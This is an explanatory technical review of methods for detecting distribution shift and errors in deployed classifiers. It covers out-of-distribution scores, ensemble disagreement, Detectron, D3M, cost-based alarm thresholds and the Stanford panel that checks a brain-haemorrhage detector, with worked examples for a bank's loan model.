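Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that neither low confidence nor a large Mahalanobis distance is the same as the input coming from a different source. Low confidence means that the network can't choose between its classes, and a large Mahalanobis distance means that the input's features are atypical. A network that learned only to tell cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars, the network will confidently call it a truck.

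Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from images of the three training classes, with an AUROC of 0.537. The features of cats and dogs overlapped because the network had never been trained to distinguish them. On larger networks, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the OOD images, and directions that helped detect one kind of OOD image made detection worse for others.

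Confidence failed in two ways as a test for out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Some normal ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure which to name. Confidence-based scores could hardly separate these photographs from OOD ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal photographs, so confidence detected the textures no better than chance. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

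They found the same problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 96.3% of the time on its own dataset, but a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of that dataset also accepted at least 92% of the examples from two others. One of those datasets, SNLI, uses the same task and labels, so many of the model's confident answers on it may have been correct. A bank that only wants to catch errors might not mind that the threshold accepted those examples.

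Li and colleagues argue that measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. With unlimited training data on cars and trucks, the ensemble members would all converge on the same model and their mutual information would vanish, even though images of dogs would still be OOD. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made an approximate Bayesian model worse at detecting OOD images.

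Modelling the density of normal inputs doesn't solve it either. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 1.9 and −1.9 are equally rare among normal inputs. But 1.9 is six times as common among OOD inputs as among normal ones, while −1.9 is about 330 times less common. The best possible score is this ratio,

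p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

where p_id is the density of normal inputs. To compute it, the bank would have to know which unusual inputs to expect.

Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unusual images helps with similar images, but in one experiment it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on distorted photographs that the network could otherwise have classified. Li and colleagues therefore recommend deciding whether the model should handle unfamiliar inputs or flag them. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, may want the model to handle the new scanner's images.

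Paplhám and colleagues accept that OOD detection is a different task, but still see a use for epistemic uncertainty. They argue that if its purpose is to identify avoidable errors, it should shrink as the model learns more, and poor OOD detection is no evidence against it. This defence is reasonable for inputs whose correct answer is among the model's options. It doesn't help when a model that classifies cars and trucks is shown a dog, because the model will misclassify the dog however much it learns about cars and trucks.

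### Which score works for which purpose

Recent comparisons mostly support choosing the score by its purpose. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that the maximum softmax probability was better than mutual information at catching errors on normal images, because those errors came from ambiguity as well as lack of knowledge. Mutual information was more useful for separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, but notes that this can depend on the kind of shift.

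Mutual information, which measures disagreement among an ensemble's members, can be only modestly better than the maximum softmax probability at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested whether an ensemble of five networks for intensive-care patients could flag the records of newborns as unfamiliar. Mutual information achieved an AUROC of 0.752 and the maximum softmax probability 0.701. The comparison used a single trained ensemble, so the gap might differ in another training run.

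To test how well uncertainty estimates catch errors, Hofman and colleagues had models abstain on the ImageNet photographs with the most uncertain predictions and measured their accuracy on the rest. A single network was highly competitive with the more elaborate methods, so the bank may gain little from an ensemble if it only wants to send doubtful cases to a human.

Disagreement also turned out to be less useful for choosing which cases to label than the early work on committees suggests. On two tabular datasets, most of the methods that Hofman and colleagues tested did no better than choosing cases at random. No method beat using an ordinary network and labelling the cases where its two most likely answers were closest in probability.

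Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by performance on each task and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table shows the correlations for CIFAR-10H, the median for the DCIC image datasets (excluding three with unstable rankings), and APPA-REAL, a set of faces with human guesses of age.

| Rankings compared with the ranking by regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
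|---|---|---|---|
| Regret in another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Catching errors of any kind | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Detecting very different OOD images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Choosing cases to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

A method that is good at finding avoidable errors may be poor at detecting OOD inputs. Avoidable errors closely match errors of any kind partly because of the data, since images with a high regret usually have a high error rate too. On one dataset of tree photographs, where the remaining errors came mostly from ambiguity, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

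Hofman and colleagues also illustrate what can happen when data change over time. They used a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that kept learning from new labelled cases. When the inputs abruptly moved to a region with noisier labels, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the trees learned about the new region, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high. A deployed ensemble that receives no labels can't reduce its disagreement this way, so its members may go on disagreeing for as long as the new inputs keep coming.

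## Raising an alarm when the disagreement rate rises

The simplest monitor of this kind counts how often two models agree in each window of recent cases. Suppose the bank's two default models normally agree on 92% of applications, but on only 85% of the latest 500. If the applications are independent and the bank knows the normal rate exactly, the standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 1.2 points,

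so the fall of 7 points is about 5.8 standard errors. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm at anything below 90%, and would detect a fall to 88% about 92% of the time. If the bank repeats the test every week, it needs one of the sequential thresholds described earlier.

The evidence is weaker if the normal rate is itself an estimate or if the applications are not independent. If the normal rate comes from another sample of 500 applications, the fall is only 3.5 standard errors. If applications arrive through brokers in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 500 of them provide as much information as 135 independent ones. The fall is then 3.0 standard errors, even if the normal rate is known exactly.

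A large rise in disagreement doesn't show how much the error rate has changed, because disagreement also depends on how many errors the models share. If two models are each wrong on 10% of applications, and both are wrong on 6%, they disagree on 8%. Disagreement rises to 15% if each error rate rises to 13.5% and the shared errors stay at 6%, or if the error rates stay at 10% and the shared errors fall to 2.5%.

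*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) shows that the agreement rate equals the deployed model's accuracy only when the deployed model shares exactly half of the other model's errors. In its smallest example, two models are each wrong on two of four cases and share one error, so agreement and accuracy are both 50%.

The models' shared answer can also change while the agreement rate stays the same. Suppose both models used to predict default for 16% of applicants and repayment for 76%, and now the shares are 26% and 66%. They still agree on 92% of applications, but a chi-square test on the four combinations of answers gives 37.8 for 500 applications, far above the threshold of 7.8. The bank should therefore track the combinations as well as the agreement rate.

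*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring for risk decisions, predicts that disagreement will cause fewer false alarms than signals from a single model, because models tend to keep agreeing when a shift doesn't affect their decision boundary. A model retrained on recent labels could reveal drift that affects all the older models alike, but retraining may lag by weeks or months. The bank's concept drift would not affect the disagreement rate even with a retrained model, because that model would still predict repayment for applicants with a clean record. To detect the drift, the bank would have to compare the models' probabilities.

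The bank also has to measure the normal disagreement rate again after each model update. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement*, the old and new versions of a model agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases in realistic updates. An update that changes 5% of a model's answers can raise its disagreement rate with a second model by up to 5 percentage points on the same cases.

### Finding the model that changed

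With three models, A, B and C, the bank can see which pairs have started to disagree. If A disagrees more with both B and C, while B and C agree as often as before, the bank should suspect A. If all three pairs disagree more, it should suspect the inputs.

When only two answers are possible, three models either all agree or leave one model alone. If D_AB is the disagreement rate between A and B, then

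share of cases on which A is alone = (D_AB + D_AC − D_BC) / 2.

| | D_AB | D_AC | D_BC | A alone | B alone | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 8% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Suspect A | 15% | 15% | 8% | 11% | 4% | 4% |
| Suspect the inputs | 15% | 15% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

In 500 applications, A would be alone on 55 instead of 20. This rise is about 8 standard errors, so the count is more sensitive than the agreement rate of a single pair. With more than two possible answers, all three models can differ, so the bank should count the cases directly instead of using the formula.

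Under stronger assumptions, the same three rates even give an estimate of each model's error rate. If the models make their errors independently, then

1 − 2D_AB = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B).

The three pairs give three equations with three unknowns, so

(1 − 2e_A)² = (1 − 2D_AB)(1 − 2D_AC) / (1 − 2D_BC).

In the normal row, each model has an estimated error rate of 4.2%. In the second row, A's estimate rises to 11.8% while the other two stay at 4.2%. The equations have another solution in which every model is nearly always wrong, so the bank also has to assume that its models are better than chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates each classifier's accuracy using a similar product structure in the covariances between classifiers' answers.

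Models that learned from the same loan records are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose all three models are wrong about the same 12% of applications, and each alone is wrong about another 4%. Every pair disagrees on 8%, so the method estimates an error rate of 4.2%, but each model's true error rate is 16%. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) points out that an earlier method based on agreement rates assumes independent errors and data that don't change over time. A bank that monitors drift would have to assume at least that the data are stable within each window.

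Identifying the changed model requires that the other two haven't changed together, though the models' errors needn't be fully independent. If B and C come from the same provider and an update changes both in the same way, the rates can match the second row of the table even though A is unchanged. New inputs can also produce this pattern, for instance if A wasn't trained on customers who apply by phone and the other two were. A may even be the only model that is right, if it alone was trained on recent repayments.

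The bank can narrow down the cause by running A on the fixed set of old applications described earlier. If A's answers haven't changed, the new applications are the more likely cause. If they have changed, the bank needs labels to find out whether the new answers are worse.

### Detectron

A fixed group of models may agree on unfamiliar cases because nothing in their training made them differ. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) therefore train new models to disagree with the deployed one. Their test, Detectron, checks whether the new models learn to disagree more easily on a new batch than on old data.

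The bank divides its old labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a held-out set. It then copies the deployed model f and continues training the copy, g, to give the correct labels on the training set and any answer except f's on the new batch. With n new cases, the training loss is proportional to

Σ_old ℓ(g(x), y) + 1/(n + 1) × Σ_new ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)).

The first loss, ℓ, is the usual cross-entropy, −ln of the probability g assigns to the correct label. The second, ℓ̃, is the average of −ln of the probability g assigns to each class other than f's answer. The factor 1/(n + 1) gives the training set priority over the new batch. Counted in answers rather than loss, disagreeing on all 50 cases of a new batch is worth slightly less (50/51) than one correct answer on the training set. Training stops if accuracy on the validation set drops by more than 5%, or after a set number of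 passes through the data.

g can disagree with f more easily on an unfamiliar case, because disagreeing on a familiar one usually means also getting similar old cases wrong. The bank removes the new cases on which the first copy disagreed with f, trains another copy on the rest, and repeats this for up to five copies in all. The statistic φ is the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagreed with f.

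Copies can learn to contradict f on some familiar cases too, especially in a small batch. The bank therefore repeats the procedure on 100 random batches of the same size from the held-out set. It raises an alarm if φ for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of these 100 values. For example, suppose the copies contradict f on 30 of 50 new cases. If they contradict f on more than 20 of 50 held-out cases in only five of the 100 rounds, the bank raises an alarm.

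This calibration may involve training 500 copies, but the bank can do it before deployment. Each new batch then requires training up to five more copies. In one experiment with 100 images per batch, ten training steps per copy were enough to separate shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly. After too much training, the copies disagreed with f on nearly everything in both kinds of batch, so the disagreement rate no longer distinguished them.

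A variant of Detectron averages the probabilities from f and its copies for each case and computes the entropy of the average. It then compares the entropies of the new and held-out batches with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend this variant because it has higher detection rates, although the disagreement rate is easier to interpret. In their tests, f was often wrong on cases where the copies disagreed early.

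The procedure does not check whether f has become less accurate. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a large enough excess of disagreement on new cases implies that the inputs have changed, but that change may be harmless. All three shifts in their main comparison lowered accuracy, so the comparison does not measure how often harmless shifts cause false alarms.

### When training for disagreement fails

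Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, when there are more than two classes, a model can perfectly minimise the loss used to train the copies and still not reach the largest possible disagreement.

For example, suppose there are five classes, both parts of the loss have equal weight, and a certain kind of image is three times as common in the new data as in the old. To make disagreement rise as much as possible from old data to new, g should contradict f on these images. But the loss is lowest when g assigns a probability of 25% to f's answer and 18.75% to each of the other four classes, so f's answer is still the most probable and g agrees with f. With K classes, g starts to disagree only when the images are more than K − 1 times as common as in the old data.

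Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss that avoids the problem. With it, they found a larger rise in disagreement than with existing losses in almost 80% of the settings they tested for error limits. It also improved detection of harmful shifts. The problem doesn't affect models with two classes, like the bank's.

The type of model also matters. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to models that keep learning from a stream of data. They split each new batch in two and trained a copy of an ensemble on each half, with the ensemble's own answers reversed. They then compared how much the members disagreed within each copy. For three simulated streams of 90,000 cases with sudden changes, the table gives the average number of cases before detection and, in brackets, the number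 of false alarms over the whole stream.

| Method | SEA0 | RBF2 | Hyp1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, neural networks | 365 (1) | 910 (4) | 490 (0) |
| Disagreement, incremental trees | 2,025 (0) | 2,840 (12) | 2,000 (18) |
| Input test (IBDD) | 86 (113) | 60 (147) | 64 (108) |
| Error rate, with labels (HDDM_A) | 71 (0) | 1,781 (8) | 61 (2) |

The input test raised so many alarms that one was likely to come soon after any change, which makes the test look fast. Disagreement between small neural networks gave far fewer false alarms. With incremental decision trees, detection was slow and often unreliable. Sá Neves and colleagues attribute this to how such trees learn, adding new branches but rarely revising old ones, so that a few reversed answers change them little.

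Detectron worked well with the gradient-boosted trees that Ginsberg and colleagues used for the heart-disease data, so this doesn't rule out all trees. These experiments also don't show that disagreement can detect a change in p(y|x) without labels when the inputs stay the same. The method of Sá Neves and colleagues needs labels to measure the ensemble's current error rate, which it uses to adjust its training.

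### D3M

Detectron needs the training data for as long as the model is in use, but a hospital may have to delete patient records or keep them off the device that runs the model. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues, who carried out the hospital study described at the start, presented Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a method that does not need the training data once the model is in use.

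D3M replaces the last layer of a neural network with a Bayesian one. For each input x, this layer gives a normal distribution over the class scores instead of a single score for each class. To get the deployed model's answer ȳ, the bank draws many sets of scores, converts each set into probabilities, averages the probabilities and takes the most probable class.

The monitor uses further random draws. For each case i in a batch of m, the bank draws a set of scores, divides the scores by a temperature τ, converts them into probabilities and picks a class ŷᵢ at random according to those probabilities. This gives one set of alternative answers for the batch. After K such draws, the statistic is the highest disagreement rate among them:

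φ = max over k = 1, …, K of (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}.

The expression 1{…} is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues use K = 5,000. Before deployment, they compute φ for 1,000 random batches of held-out old data. The monitor raises an alarm when φ for a new batch reaches the 1 − α quantile of these values, where α is the intended false-alarm rate per test.

Suppose that in batches of 50 familiar cases, each sampled answer has a 5% chance of differing from the model's. The average disagreement rate is 5%, but the highest of 5,000 rates is usually 18% or 20%, and it reaches 24% in about 2% of batches. If the chance doubles to 10%, the highest rate will almost certainly reach 24%. The highest rate also depends on m and K, so the bank must use the same batch size and settings before and after deployment.

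At a temperature of 1, the probability that a sampled answer differs from the model's answer is one minus the model's confidence in that answer, because both come from averaging the same probabilities. Since the draws for different cases are independent, φ depends only on those confidences and on chance. D3M is therefore closer to a test for falling confidence than its description suggests, and it can't detect errors that the model makes with unchanged confidence. Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in all their experiments except the cancer-image experiment, where they used 2 to make the samples more varied.

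| Monitor | What the bank must keep | Work for each new batch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | A second model and the normal agreement rate | Run both models |
| Detectron | The deployed model, labelled training and validation data, 100 reference values | Train up to five models |
| D3M | The deployed model with its Bayesian last layer, 1,000 reference values | Run the model once and draw samples |

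A bank can't add D3M to just any model, because it has to train the Bayesian layer first. The layer can use features from a language model, but Nguyen and colleagues state on their project page that D3M doesn't work when a language model classifies text by following a prompt.

### Detection rates with few cases

The table compares the methods on three standard datasets. It gives the share of batches of 10 and 50 cases that raised an alarm. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images, the new cases come from a hospital whose images were not in the training data. For CIFAR-10, the new cases are the photographs of CIFAR-10.1. In the heart-disease data, the original patients are from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new cases are patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

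| Method | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% | 13% | 46% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 11% | 59% | 3% | 4% | 15% | 98% |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 10% | 13% | 23% | 74% | 2% | 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 14% | 82% | 33% | 68% | 13% | 64% |
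| Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 35% | 92% | 45% | 100% |
| D3M | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% | 38% | 69% |

A plain disagreement rate can miss a shift that other measures detect. With batches of 50 tissue images, disagreement among the ordinary ensemble's members raised an alarm in 13% of batches, hardly more than chance, while their entropy raised one in 82%. The members' predictions had become less certain without differing from one another. Detectron's copies, which were trained to disagree, detected the same shift with ten images.

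The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Nguyen and colleagues give 10% as the false-alarm rate per test for all experiments, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those of Ginsberg and colleagues, who used 5%, so D3M was allowed twice as many false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also left out training runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate exceeded 10% on fresh unshifted data, and continued until they had ten acceptable runs. A bank could do the same, because this check needs only old data. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings for a high detection rate, which a bank can't do without examples of the harmful shift it wants to detect.

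D3M's results varied a lot between training runs. With 50 heart-disease records, the average was 69% and the standard deviation 33 points. With 20 records, the average was only 25%, lower than with ten, and the standard deviation was 28 points. A bank that trains the model once might therefore get a good monitor or a poor one. With 200 records, the average was 99% and the standard deviation 1 point, so D3M seems better suited to larger batches.

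The hospital study was a more realistic test, with records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and batches of 200. Tests based on the distance between old and new data raised many alarms over the benign drift from one half-year to the next, while D3M raised few. To create the harmful age shift, the researchers added patients over 85 to the test data of the model trained on younger adults. D3M detected this shift more often as the share of older patients grew, so its few alarms over the benign drift were not simply due to low sensitivity.

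The age shift was easy to detect, though, and all the methods detected it. In the younger group, 0.8% of patients died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% in the older group. The evidence that D3M handles benign shifts better comes from one model and one kind of gradual change.

### What the proof for D3M assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, which searches through every model of a given type whose error rate on old data is at or below a set limit. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement between any of these models and the deployed one is higher on new data than on old. The proof covers two-class models and independent cases. It assumes that one rule gives the correct label for every input, that this rule is among the models searched, and that it doesn't change after deployment, so the proof doesn't cover concept drift.

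If the shift is harmful under these assumptions, at least one rival model must disagree with the deployed one more often than before, because the correct rule is one of the rivals and does so. But disagreement can also rise when the shift is harmless. A network trained on handwriting may read typed digits correctly while a rival that is equally accurate on handwriting misreads them. Disagreement then rises, although the deployed network makes no more errors than before. The proven limit on false alarms doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to benign shifts, defined as those in which no rival's disagreement rises.

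In the paper, inferring a rise in errors from a rise in disagreement requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the deployed model's old error rate, and κ is an upper limit on the distance between the old and new inputs, measured as the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. As written, this condition can't hold when κ is above zero, because the cases on which two fixed models disagree are a set of inputs, so their share can't rise by more than κ. The theorems therefore concern a rise in disagreement, and inferring a higher error rate from it needs a separate justification.

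The limit on false alarms per test is

α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d)),

where n is the number of training cases, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and ε₀ is a safety margin on the error rate. With a margin of 5 points, the second term becomes small only when n is well above 400 times d. That is feasible for simple models but not for a network with millions of parameters, where d can be in the millions too.

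The idealised monitor can also miss a harmful shift if the deployed model was inaccurate to begin with. If the model's error rate is 10%, rivals with error rates of up to 10% can disagree with it on as many as 20% of old cases. Suppose one rival does, and another's disagreement rises from 5% on old data to 18% on new data. The largest disagreement may still be no higher than before, and the detection rate is then no better than about the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a more accurate model, which limits how much rivals can disagree with it on old data.

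The bank's loan model breaks the assumption of a fixed correct rule, because two applicants with the same form can have different outcomes. The form has one field, so only four rules are possible, and none of the other three matches the deployed model's 84% accuracy on old data. The idealised monitor therefore finds no rival and raises no alarm when the phone app increases the error rate from 16% to 19%. D3M as implemented might still detect the change. If the model is 60% sure about applicants with a late payment and 90% sure about the rest, its average confidence falls from 84% to 81% as the late-payment group grows.

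## Checking each case with a panel of models, and what its alarms are worth

The bank can't tell from an alarm about a batch of 500 applications which applicants got a wrong answer. To correct individual answers in time, it needs a monitor that flags single cases. For example, it could run every application through a panel of other models and send the application to a loan officer if the panel disagrees with the deployed model.

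A panel's flags can be good enough to show that the error rate has changed but not good enough to pick out the wrong answers. Suppose the panel flags 80% of the deployed model's errors and 10% of its correct answers. At an error rate of 5%, the bank expects 135 flags per 1,000 applications. If the error rate doubles, it expects 170. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 11, so the rise is good evidence that something has changed. But fewer than half of the 170 flagged answers are wrong, and the loan officer has to check them all.

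*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of alarm on chest X-rays from two British hospital groups. The system flags single X-rays that look unusual, most of which had quality problems that staff could fix. The threshold is slightly above the 90th percentile of the hospital's own images, so the system flags nearly 10% of them whether or not anything is wrong. To monitor whole periods, it runs a CUSUM chart of how often the AI reports each finding, adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers used simulation to set the chart's threshold so that each alarm has about a 5% chance of going off over the whole run if nothing has changed.

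### How many alarms are right

If e is the deployed model's error rate, d the share of errors that the monitor flags and f the share of correct answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = de / (de + f(1 − e)).

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. The table gives it for 1,000 cases, with d = 80% and f = 10%.

| Error rate | Errors | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right |
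|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The monitor tells errors from correct answers equally well in every row, and its AUROC would be the same. Most of its flags in the last row are wrong because there are 99 correct answers for every error. For half of the flags to be right at that error rate, f would have to fall from 10% to 0.8%.

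Tests on data with many errors therefore make a monitor's flags look too reliable. If half of the answers in a test set were wrong, 89% of this monitor's flags would be right. To avoid this, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report Error Detection*, had language models proofread 1,000 real radiology reports with no errors added. With a single prompt, the system flagged 192 reports, of which only 12 (6%) contained an error. In a later version, a cheaper model first removed irrelevant text, and the system rechecked each suspected error with a separate prompt. This version flagged 88 reports, of which 14 (16%) contained an error.

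At $3 for each report a person reviewed, the total cost fell from $586 to $270, or from about $49 to $19 per error found. The reviewers looked only at flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors every version missed.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Reviewing flags can be worthwhile even if 93% of them are wrong. Let r be the cost of a review, m the cost of an error that nobody corrects, and p the probability that an answer is wrong. If reviewers correct every error they see, a review is worthwhile when

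p > r / m.

This is a special case of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) for decisions where different mistakes have different costs. If a review costs €10 and a missed error costs €500, the bank should review every application with more than a 2% chance of a wrong answer.

The bank needs labelled cases to find out how often the model is wrong at each level of agreement, because a panel's votes are not probabilities. It can then compare thresholds. The table assumes 1,000 applications with 50 errors and €10 per review. The strict threshold flags 60% of errors and 2% of correct answers, while the loose one flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct answers.

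| Policy | Reviews | Errors found | Total cost if a missed error costs €50 | Total cost if it costs €200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | €2,500 | €10,000 |
| Strict threshold | 49 | 30 | €1,490 | €4,490 |
| Loose threshold | 135 | 40 | €1,850 | €3,350 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

The loose threshold adds 86 reviews and finds ten more errors, so it is better only if catching an error is worth more than 8.6 reviews. Only 12% of the additional flags are right, so the overall figure of 30% is misleading for this choice.

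Staff time may limit the number of reviews before cost does. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026) sets the alarm threshold by how much work the alarms create, but does not test whether this helps patients. False alarms take time to review, and Kim and colleagues point out that radiologists who get too many also start to ignore the warnings.

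### Five networks check a brain-scan detector

The Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), developed at Stanford University, uses a panel of models to check a product whose inner workings the hospital can't see. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring Model*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested it on a commercial brain-bleed detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The detector says whether a CT scan of the head shows a haemorrhage and marks suspicious slices, but gives no probability. Five networks of different designs, trained by the researchers on 18,370 public scans, answer the same yes-or-no question. The number that agree with the detector determines how much the radiologist should trust its result.

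| Confidence in the detector | If it reports a haemorrhage | If it reports none | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | All five agree | All five agree | Go ahead with its answer |
| Similar | Three or four agree | One to four agree | Take a closer look |
| Decreased | At most two agree | None agree | Don't rely on its answer; read the scan in the usual way or get a second opinion |

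The researchers chose these levels with radiologists, based on the detector's accuracy at each one. The wording of the actions comes from both the preprint and a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026).

The test used 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
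|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The 1,479 scans mostly showed either obvious bleeding or a clearly normal brain. The 138 mostly showed extremely subtle haemorrhages or features that closely resembled one. The detector and all five networks missed a haemorrhage in 117 of the 138 and reported one that wasn't there in the other 21. In a separate analysis of 281 scans, blood volume was the main factor behind full agreement when there was a haemorrhage. The panel is therefore least likely to help with small haemorrhages, which are also the easiest for a radiologist to overlook.

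The panel unanimously endorsed 138 of the detector's 592 errors, or 23%. Fang and colleagues describe the 138 as a small share of all scans, about 4%, but worry that such agreement could give doctors false confidence. At one of the two sites in the study by Luis and colleagues, readers accepted the AI's answers increasingly often over three months, which the researchers interpret as growing automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

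The detector did poorly in this test, finding only 60% of the haemorrhages, although it correctly classified 96% of the scans without one. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, gives averages of 90% and 95% for commercial systems. A better detector would leave fewer errors for the panel to find, and those might be the subtle cases that the panel also misses.

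### What the alarms gained

To estimate the benefit, Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would review every case of decreased confidence and always get it right. They resampled the scans so that haemorrhages made up 30%, 15% or 5% of them. The last two columns of the table, and the accuracy of the positive answers, are calculated from their published counts and rates.

| Detector's answer | Scans with a haemorrhage | Accuracy of these answers | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms, as a share of all scans | Errors found per 1,000 scans | Alarms that are right |
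|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 30% | 87% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | about 50% |
| Haemorrhage | 15% | 74% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | about 70% |
| Haemorrhage | 5% | 46% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | about 90% |
| No haemorrhage | 30% | 85% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | about 70% |
| No haemorrhage | 15% | 93% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | about 50% |
| No haemorrhage | 5% | 98% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | about 20% |

The published accuracy gain and false-alarm rate have different denominators. The gain is relative to the detector's accuracy among answers of the same kind, positive or negative. When 5% of scans show a haemorrhage, only 46% of the detector's positive answers are right, and a relative gain of 38% raises this to 63%. David Larson, who co-leads the Stanford laboratory, confirmed this reading in an interview with Carey in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*. The preprint defines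 the false-alarm rate ambiguously, but its figures are consistent only if the denominator is all scans.

As haemorrhages become rarer, a larger share of the detector's positive answers is wrong, so alarms about positive answers are right more often. Its negative answers become more reliable, so alarms about those are more often false, which is the same base-rate problem as in the 1% row of the earlier table.

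According to the preprint, false alarms about negative answers did not exceed the gains at the two lower levels. By its own figures, this is barely true at 15% and false at 5%, where the false-alarm rate is 1.4% and the gain is 0.41%. The journal version appeared in October 2025. Stanford Medicine's summary of it, *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, contradicts the preprint's claim, saying that unnecessary reviews outweighed the gains at lower levels. The 2026 policy brief says this often happens at low levels.

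Whether the reviews are worthwhile also depends on how much worse a missed haemorrhage is than an unnecessary review, which these percentages don't measure. At the 5% level, about 18 alarms about negative answers per 1,000 scans would reveal about four missed haemorrhages. The reviews are therefore worthwhile if missing a haemorrhage is more than about five times as bad as doing a review, which seems very likely. A more serious weakness is that, at this level, the detector misses about 20 haemorrhages per 1,000 scans, and about 16 of them trigger no alarm. A looser threshold would catch more of them but raise more false alarms.

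These estimates are probably optimistic, since radiologists also make mistakes and the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the detector's results. Resampling changes only how common haemorrhages are, but haemorrhages in real outpatients may be smaller or harder to see.

A hospital that wants to use the figures should also count its own haemorrhage cases first. The preprint links the 30% level to emergency patients and the 15% level to inpatients. But in one hospital's count of 8,935 scans from 2024, reported in the same preprint, haemorrhages appeared in 35% of inpatients' scans and 7% of emergency scans.

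### How large a panel, and how much training data

Fang and colleagues varied the panel from one to five networks and measured how well it found the detector's errors across all thresholds. A measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right improved up to four networks and then levelled off. The corresponding measure for correct answers kept improving up to five. They did not test larger panels, so the best size could be larger.

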